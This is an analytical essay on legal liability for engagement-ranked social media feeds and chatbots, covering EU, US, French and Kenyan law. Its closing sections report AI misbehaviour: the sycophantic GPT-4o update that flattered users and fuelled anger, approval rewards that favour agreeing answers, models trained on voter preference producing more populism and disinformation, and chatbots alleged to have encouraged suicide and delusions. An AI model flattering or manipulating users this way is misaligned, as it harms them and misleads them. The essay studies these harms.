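The Supreme Court limits the punitive damages that such anger can produce. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that these should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and that the most important consideration is how reprehensible the conduct was. Judges ask, among other things, whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant disregarded others' safety, and whether the harm resulted from malice, deceit or accident. Proof of purpose therefore supports a larger award, but the jury in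 K.G.M.'s case set punitive damages no higher than the compensation.

Lawyers allege intent even in cases that don't require it. The Buffalo families sued for negligence and defective design, yet Gupta Wessler's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants Kimberly J. Salter, et al* (2026) accuses the companies of "intentionally designing a product" that addicts people. It also argues that Section 230 does not bar claims based on knowing misconduct. Under that reading, proof of knowledge would help plaintiffs overcome the immunity even when their claim doesn't require it. The Fourth Circuit has rejected that reading, and New York's highest court ended the families' case without adopting it.

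In Europe, proving intent adds less because the directive provides for compensation but not punishment, and most civil cases there have no jury. A memo about hostility would mainly help to show that the danger was discoverable, which the company could otherwise dispute.

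## Laws that dispense with intent, presume it or make it a crime

Product liability still requires an injured person who can trace the injury to the feed. The European Union has written a rule that requires neither an injury nor an intent to cause one. California's legislature passed a bill that would have presumed part of what a platform knows, but the governor vetoed it. French prosecutors are trying to bring a ranking algorithm under an existing criminal offence that requires intent.

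### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including any "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse". They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender.

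Neither article refers to the company's intent. An effect the company could have foreseen counts even if nobody there did, and a careless assessment is a breach even if the feed has hurt no one. American tort law, by contrast, gives firms a reason not to test. If the invented firm had enough European users, it would have to include its two-point result in its assessment. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the company must publish a version of the assessment. The head of product could keep the engagement feed only by showing that the firm had taken proportionate measures against the risk.

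State of mind matters again when the European Commission, which enforces these duties, decides on a fine. The Commission can find a breach and order a company to end it without proving any mental state, but Article 74 allows fines only for breaches committed "intentionally or negligently". Negligence is not hard to prove against a company that runs experiments on its users every day. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion on its 2025 revenue.

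It is harder to say what "civic discourse" means, because the Act doesn't define it and its articles never mention polarisation. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta partly because Facebook and Instagram were showing people less political content, which it suspected might harm civic discourse and elections. The Commission could therefore investigate a platform for promoting angry political posts, or for demoting political content in response to them.

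### What the Commission has found about feeds

By the end of 2025, the Commission had fined only X under the Act, and the fine was for breaches of transparency, not for ranking. X had sold "verified" badges without checking who was buying them, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted its public data. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, wrongly attributes the fine to X's failures against disinformation and hate speech. The fine was €120 million, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) ("EU accepts corrective measures from X after the fine imposed in late 2025").

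The Commission is investigating X's ranking separately. It added the algorithms to its investigation in January 2025, after Elon Musk, X's owner, hosted and streamed an interview with Alice Weidel, a leader of the German far right, according to a Politico report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It told X to hand over internal documents about the recommender and to preserve records of changes to it for the rest of the year. In January 2026 it extended the inquiry to X's new ranking system, which is adapted from Grok. It does not appear to have published a finding on either system. The order to preserve records may still help anyone who needs X's past settings.

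The European Commission has gone further with TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026) concerns what it calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, and it faults both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it. The preliminary finding is not binding, although the headline of Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) makes it sound like an order. TikTok can inspect the evidence, reply and offer commitments before the Commission decides.

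A July 2026 finding against Facebook and Instagram, apparently also preliminary, concerned addictive design. It covered infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

The TikTok finding describes a mechanism that would work equally well with political videos, but the Commission applied it to mental health, where "vulnerable adults and minors" are an identifiable group and doctors can describe the harm. The Commission's closest case to polarisation is also against TikTok. It opened that case in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. The case concerns outsiders manipulating the recommender, so even a finding against TikTok would not establish that ranking by engagement damages civic discourse.

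To make that case, the Commission could cite Milli and colleagues on what Twitter's ranking promoted, and Piccardi and colleagues on how hostile posts affect readers. The company would answer with Gauthier and colleagues, who detected no change in affective polarisation. The word "foreseeable" helps the Commission, which has to show a risk but not a completed injury. The Commission would still have to defend its reasoning before the EU's courts, which can annul a decision or reduce a fine.

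### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A company can therefore break the ban without intending to distort behaviour. An engagement-ranked feed would be banned only if it met every part of the definition. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

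| What the ban requires | Would an engagement-ranked feed meet it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Yes, if it learns to predict reactions from data |
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful |
| The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Possibly, through its effect |
| An appreciable loss of the ability to decide in an informed way | Hard to show |
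| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Easier to show for a group than for one person |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Unlikely for hostility, possible for violence |

The second requirement makes purpose relevant again. A feed isn't subliminal, since users see every post in it, and a formula that adds up predicted clicks doesn't obviously use a "purposefully manipulative" technique. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept that a system can learn to manipulate people without its provider intending it to. The best candidate is therefore a recommender trained for long-term engagement, like the one that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated. X's published formula is a much worse candidate because it counts only immediate reactions.

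The requirement of an impaired decision is hard to meet because the experiments on feeds measured feelings and opinions. Someone who likes the other party two points less can still make an informed choice about how to vote. Gauthier and colleagues come closest to showing an impaired decision. They found that users who switched to X's algorithm began following more conservative activists, which they probably would not have done otherwise. But following an account after seeing its posts is ordinary persuasion, and nothing in the experiment suggests that these users' judgement was impaired.

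The Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly as harm to physical health, psychological health or financial interests. It does not require the provider to have intended the harm, which helps a claimant. It also warns against presuming an intention to distort behaviour where outside factors beyond the provider's control cause the distortion. A platform would cite the people who wrote the posts, and the politicians they are angry about, as such factors. On present evidence, an ordinary engagement-ranked feed probably falls outside the ban.

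### California's presumption of knowledge

SB 771, which California's legislature passed in 2025, would have applied existing civil rights statutes to social media platforms with annual revenue above $100 million. One of them, the Ralph Act, protects people from violence and threats because of characteristics such as race, religion and political affiliation. A platform that broke one of these statutes through its algorithms, or aided someone else who did, would have faced a penalty of up to $1 million for an intentional, knowing or wilful violation and up to $500,000 for a reckless one. The court could have doubled the penalty if the victim was a minor.

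In an unusual provision on proof, the bill treated every platform as having "actual knowledge of the operations of its own algorithms", including how and when they deliver content to some users and not others. A company could not have rebutted this by showing that its engineers had never examined how the algorithms worked.

Suppose that the canvasser's attacker acted out of hatred for the canvasser's party, which would break the Ralph Act. To hold the invented firm liable for helping, the canvasser would normally have to prove what particular employees knew. Under SB 771 the firm would have counted as knowing that its ranker was sending the attacker one denunciation of the party after another. But this presumption covered how posts reach users, not what users do afterwards. The canvasser would still have had to prove the most important part, that the firm knew the attacker would hit someone,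 by showing what particular employees knew.

Its main benefit would have been to stop companies from gaining an advantage by not investigating. It would also have meant that claimants did not have to rely on the contested doctrine of collective knowledge.

The objection of principle is that the presumption can be false. The owner of an opaque system may be unable to explain it, as Bathaee argued, and a penalty for a "knowing" violation is meant for people who knew. A defender of the bill can answer that only the company can find out how its system works, and that it has usually chosen the opacity because it is profitable. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for its ignorance, but it would justify a penalty for carelessness better than one for knowledge.

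Opponents also worried that the bill would suppress lawful speech. A platform facing $1 million for each violation, and deemed to have part of the required knowledge, would have had good reason to remove anything that might later look like a threat. Some advocates for Palestinian rights feared that criticism of Israel would be among the first speech removed. The industry argued that the bill conflicted with the First Amendment and Section 230. Its drafters had tried to prevent this with a clause allowing courts to treat the use of an algorithm as the platform's own act, separate from the message of the posts. The clause would probably not have persuaded a federal court in California, because the Ninth Circuit regards matching users with content as publishing.

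Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared its aim but called it "premature", and wanted to find out first whether existing civil rights law was adequate. That is hard to find out by waiting, because Section 230 means courts rarely test existing law against a ranking algorithm.

### A federal duty of care

Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act in November 2025. The bill would change Section 230 itself, which only Congress can do. It would require social media companies with more than a million users to take reasonable care in designing, testing and running recommendation algorithms to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death. A company that failed to do so would lose its immunity, and the victim could sue it in federal court for compensatory and punitive damages. Curtis connected the bill with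 the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah two months earlier.

An earlier proposal, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021, would have lifted the immunity only where a platform knowingly or recklessly made a personalised recommendation that materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury. Curtis and Kelly's bill requires only negligence but covers fewer injuries. Neither bill would compensate anyone for hostility, and neither appears to have become law.

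For the canvasser, the newer bill would remove the first obstacle but leave the later ones. Its duty is to prevent foreseeable injury, and a court could find, as New York's highest court did in the Buffalo families' case, that the attack was too extraordinary. The bill is more generous than many states' rules on causation, because the injury need only be partly attributable to the algorithm. But it forbids enforcement based on the viewpoint of users' speech. A claimant who argues that the algorithm should have shown the attacker fewer denunciations of one party would have trouble keeping within that limit, apart from the First Amendment.

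### The French criminal investigation

The French case began with two complaints that reached the Paris prosecutor's office on 12 January 2025, one from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official. They alleged that somebody was using X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The Kyiv Post reported that the member was Éric Bothorel, whose complaint pointed to changes in X's recommendations and the possible amplification of certain content. In July 2025 the prosecutors asked the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate X and individuals connected with it.

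Prosecutors then extended the investigation to Holocaust denial by Grok, X's chatbot, in November 2025, and to sexual deepfakes two months later. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, which neither attended. On 6 May they passed the case to investigating judges. The Parquet de Paris (2026) lists the suspected offences under nine headings, most of which concern sexual images or personal data. The relevant one here is "falsification" of the functioning of an automated data-processing system, committed by an organised group.

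That offence comes from a law against hacking, the *Loi Godfrain* (1988), which originally punished anyone who interfered with a system "intentionally and in disregard of the rights of others". The present text, Article 323-2 of the penal code, punishes obstructing or distorting a system's functioning and no longer contains those words. Prosecutors must still prove intent, because Article 121-3 requires it for an offence of this gravity unless the statute says otherwise. Course notes from Université Paris-Saclay distinguish this deliberate interference from a lesser offence, unauthorised access that unintentionally changes a system's functioning. Prosecutors cannot rely on the lesser offence against X, because X needs nobody's permission to access its own servers.

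Prosecutors would first have to prove that somebody distorted how X's ranking works. This is difficult when the suspect is the owner, who decides how it is supposed to work. In *Arrêt n°2790 du 7 janvier 2020* (2020), the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, considered accounting software that let pharmacists erase cash sales before closing their books. The tax authorities wanted to prosecute the companies that had made and sold it. The court held that people with the right to access and modify data do not commit these offences by deleting it, provided they don't hide the deletions from other users of the system.

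The proviso may give prosecutors their best argument. In a parallel investigation of TikTok, which includes an allegation of the same kind, the Parquet de Paris (2025) described its inquiry as comparing how the algorithm works with how the company presents it to users. On that theory, secretly boosting one political side could be a distortion, because the feed would not be what users believed it was. No court appears to have accepted this theory for a recommender system. X's lawyers will also raise the principle that French criminal law forbids convicting anyone of an offence whose elements the law has not defined.

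The theory fits an engagement objective badly. A ranker that promotes furious posts because people reply to them is working as designed. X has also published much of its code, which makes it harder to prove secrecy about anything that code discloses. Someone who quietly changed the ranking to favour one side is a more plausible defendant than someone who kept a formula knowing that it favoured angry posts.

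Second, prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly. French law generally disregards motive, so they would not need to show that anyone wanted French voters to hate each other, only that someone deliberately distorted the system. *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), a note by the law firm DDG, describes prosecutors as examining "faulty or negligent use" of automated systems, but negligence would not be enough for this offence. The note adds that executives can be personally liable for decisions, omissions or organisational failures within their control, so Musk's role in ranking decisions will be important.

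The French code defines an organised group as people who came together to prepare an offence. Proof of such a group raises the maximum prison sentence from five years to ten, with a fine of €300,000. For a company of X's size, the threat of prison for individuals matters more than the fine.

The prosecutors have asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that requires serious or consistent evidence but is not a finding of guilt. If they failed to appear, a warrant would have the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for this step against Musk in a book that Noude describes. Musk denied the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

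### The Kenyan case over violence in Ethiopia

Abrham Meareg's father, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at an Ethiopian university, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021, during the war in Tigray. Facebook posts had named and attacked him and made him easier to find. His son says that he reported the posts and that Facebook did nothing until after the killing. In December 2022 he sued Meta, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher who had also received threats, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that brings constitutional cases. They sued in Nairobi because moderators there reviewed posts from Ethiopia.

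The claimants allege that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts because they drew engagement. They rely on Kenyan constitutional rights, such as life and dignity, rather than on negligence. Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private persons as well as the state, and anyone may sue in the public interest. The claimants have to show that Meta's conduct violated a right, but not that Meta wanted the violence. Kenya's guarantee of free expression excludes hate speech and incitement to violence, so Meta can't rely on it as it would on the First Amendment.

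Causation is easier to prove here than in the Charleston or Buffalo cases because these posts singled out the victim. But this mostly helps the claim that Facebook left the posts up. Proving that the ranking also contributed would require evidence held by Meta showing which people saw the posts because Facebook promoted them.

The claimants want more moderators, changes to stop the algorithm promoting hate and a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025 and let the case continue, but did not decide whether Meta was responsible. If the claimants win, they may have to collect the money in America, where courts can refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with American public policy.

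### Who can sue, and for what

| Route | State of mind | Who can start it | What it could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | None for a breach, negligence for a fine | European Commission | Changes to the feed, fines up to 6% of turnover |
| AI Act ban | Objective or effect, though the technique may need purpose | Public authorities | An end to the practice, fines up to 7% |
| SB 771 (vetoed) | Knowledge of the algorithm presumed | Victims of civil rights violations | Penalties up to $1 million each, more for minors |
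| Algorithm Accountability Act (proposed) | Negligence | People physically injured, or their families | Damages, including punitive damages |
| French penal code | Intent to distort the system | Prosecutors, or victims by complaint | Prison, fines, damages for victims |
| Kenyan constitution | None specified | Anyone, in the public interest | Compensation, court orders |

The Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws already in force that could plausibly make a company change its ranking because of hostility alone. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation for losses from a breach, but under the ordinary rules of EU and national law. A user who sued over polarisation would therefore again have to identify a recognised loss and prove that the feed caused it.

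Risk assessments published under the Act might help claimants elsewhere. A company that acknowledges in its assessment that its recommender can spread hostile political content puts part of its knowledge on record. An American claimant could quote the assessment in a complaint without waiting for discovery. It would not defeat a Section 230 defence, and companies that expect claimants to use their assessments this way have good reason to write them blandly.

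## Chatbots trained on user approval

Most legal defences for a social media feed depend on other people having written the posts, but a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its own replies. If a company trains a chatbot to please its users, and some users enjoy hearing that the other political party is as bad as they think, the company has no outside author to blame for the hostile replies.

### How approval becomes a reward

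OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbot. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Somebody at the company decides how much each signal counts, as with a feed's ranking score.

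Suppose a user asks whether the other party wants to ruin the country, and the reward is a quality score plus a weight, *w*, times the chance of a thumbs-up. A balanced answer has a quality score of 0.8 and a 40% chance of a thumbs-up, while an answer that simply agrees has a quality score of 0.6 and a 70% chance.

balanced answer: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

agreeing answer: 0.6 + 0.7*w*

The agreeing answer receives a higher reward once *w* exceeds two-thirds. A ranker with a bad weight can only promote existing posts, but training changes the model itself, so a tendency to agree learned from conversations about recipes may carry over to politics.

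*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes, for example, that chatbots tend to say yes both to a user who asks whether films are getting longer and to one who asks whether they are getting shorter. The paper attributes this partly to training on human feedback.

A company that launches whichever version of a chatbot people use more is selecting for engagement, even if it never trains a model directly on return visits or time spent. OpenAI tests each candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between answers and their "usage patterns". Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it trained models directly on time spent.

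### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the updated model was also validating doubts, urging impulsive actions and "fueling anger". The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it explained more fully that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

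OpenAI's routine tests had looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests that decided launches measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This evidence supports a finding of negligence better than a finding of a more culpable state of mind. OpenAI overrode a vague warning about a risk it knew of in general terms, but it had no measurement like the invented firm's thermometer result. The post-mortem would be more damaging in a case about a later model, because after May 2025 OpenAI, and arguably its competitors, could hardly claim that the effects of rewarding approval too heavily were unforeseeable.

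OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let behaviour problems block a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Sycophancy extends beyond one company or update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

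OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may be safer, but under the formal tests of intention, a longer horizon can make changing the user a means to that satisfaction rather than a side effect.

### What agreement does to political views

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased.

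The researchers also found that an agreeable chatbot's one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, whereas its validation made the conversation enjoyable. This result is mixed for claimants. Approval training rewards what people enjoy, so it might teach a model to validate users without teaching it to select facts to suit them. But the result also suggests that a friendly chatbot that gives facts from both sides would be a safer design and might lose little of its appeal.

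A defendant would cite *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, in which a chatbot was told to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they increased it. Arguing for someone's opinion may affect them differently from flattering them for holding it. Otherwise, these results are hard to reconcile with those on flattery.

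Holding more extreme opinions is issue polarisation, which is different from disliking opponents. Cheng and colleagues studied something closer to hostility, though not in politics. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it.

### Models trained to win votes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models are rewarded for success with an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote campaign messages based on the biographies of real candidates, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 different voters. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most voters preferred, and in a second version also on the voters' stated reasons. GPT-4o then checked messages written for a separate set of 1,024 candidates.

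| Model and training | Win rate against its untrained version | Populist messages, before and after | Messages with disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred messages | 52.4% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Qwen, with voters' reasons | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, preferred messages | 54.2% | 23.0% → 24.5% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, with voters' reasons | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

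Training turned one message that had called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" into an attack on "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, so a company could not safely rely on having given the same instruction.

The increases are real but small, between one and three and a half messages in every hundred. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse by pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in inflammatory, populist rhetoric. The model that gained the most votes was not the one that became most populist, so the experiment does not establish that populism won the votes. Sales pitches showed a similar pattern. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56% of the time, but no human voters judged the election messages. In social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen in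 one version and fell for Llama in both.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Most of these experiments put people in a political conversation they might never have started. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. The first covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second was unmodified, and the third was unmodified but followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

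The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise finds no evidence that models have the persuasive power outside studies that they show in them.

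This is good evidence against a claim that a company secretly talked its users into new opinions. It bears less on sycophancy, because the covert chatbot disagreed with people, while a chatbot trained on approval agrees with them. Users seldom ask a chatbot to change their minds, but according to Rathje and colleagues they do choose one that agrees with them. An eight-week trial measuring how an agreeable chatbot affects users' feelings towards the opposing political party would be much more useful to a court.

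### Who is the author?

Section 230 protects a service only for information that somebody else provided, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A chatbot's developer seems to fit that definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, and the statute's two main sponsors have said that it does not cover generative AI.

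When a user writes that the other party's voters are traitors and the chatbot agrees, the company's system has endorsed the user's opinion. The argument that a model only recombines its training text in response to a prompt, much as a search engine assembles a snippet, therefore has little force in this case, though it has some when a chatbot quotes a web page. No federal appeals court appears to have settled whether the argument is valid.

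A developer's staff do not read each reply before the user does, so they will rarely know that the chatbot has encouraged a particular person's hatred, but they choose the examples, reward signals and weights that make such a reply likely. Those choices are closer to authorship than ranking content is, but they don't prove purpose without evidence such as a memo proposing to reward political agreement because it keeps partisans coming back.

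Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Garcia and Raine

The leading case on chatbot speech concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment instead of Section 230, arguing that its users have a right to receive the chatbots' words, whatever produced them.

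In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. She let most of the claims proceed but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

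The argument about listeners' rights would be stronger in a political case. It lets a company claim protection without saying that the chatbot's opinions are the company's own, an admission that would help prove intent. American courts also protect political argument more strongly than any other speech. A judge who doubted that role-play with a teenager was speech might hesitate to reach the same conclusion about an adult's conversation about immigration.

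*Raine v. OpenAI* has not produced a comparable ruling. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They sued in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If true, this would be evidence that a safer design was feasible.

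In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, claiming that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for such conversations to keep people engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility, argues that Adam broke its terms of use and has listed Section 230 among its defences. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen others early in 2026. The public broadcaster KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) that families were still pursuing their claims there in December.

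Chat logs record both sides of a conversation, so they should make causation easier to investigate than it was in the Charleston case, where the complaint could not specify what the killer had seen. A father suing OpenAI told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. However, logs can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

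### Claims of harm to other people, and political claims

In both the Garcia and Raine cases, the person who died was the chatbot's user. A polarisation claim is more likely to come from somebody whom a user attacked. One of the coordinated cases is closer to that. A man killed his mother and then himself, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. New York's highest court accepted a similar foreseeability argument in the Buffalo case, but that gunman had read other people's posts rather than talked to the defendants' own systems.

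Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and raise engagement. The harms listed are mostly physical or financial, and harm to critical thinking is the closest to polarisation.

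Nobody appears to have sued over a chatbot that made its users more hostile to their political opponents. The political lawsuits over chatbots so far are about harm to reputation. In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise it on political bias in its AI.

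A deception claim would probably be the easiest for a state to bring, for example if a company advertised its chatbot as politically even-handed after finding in its own tests that the chatbot agreed with whichever side the user took.
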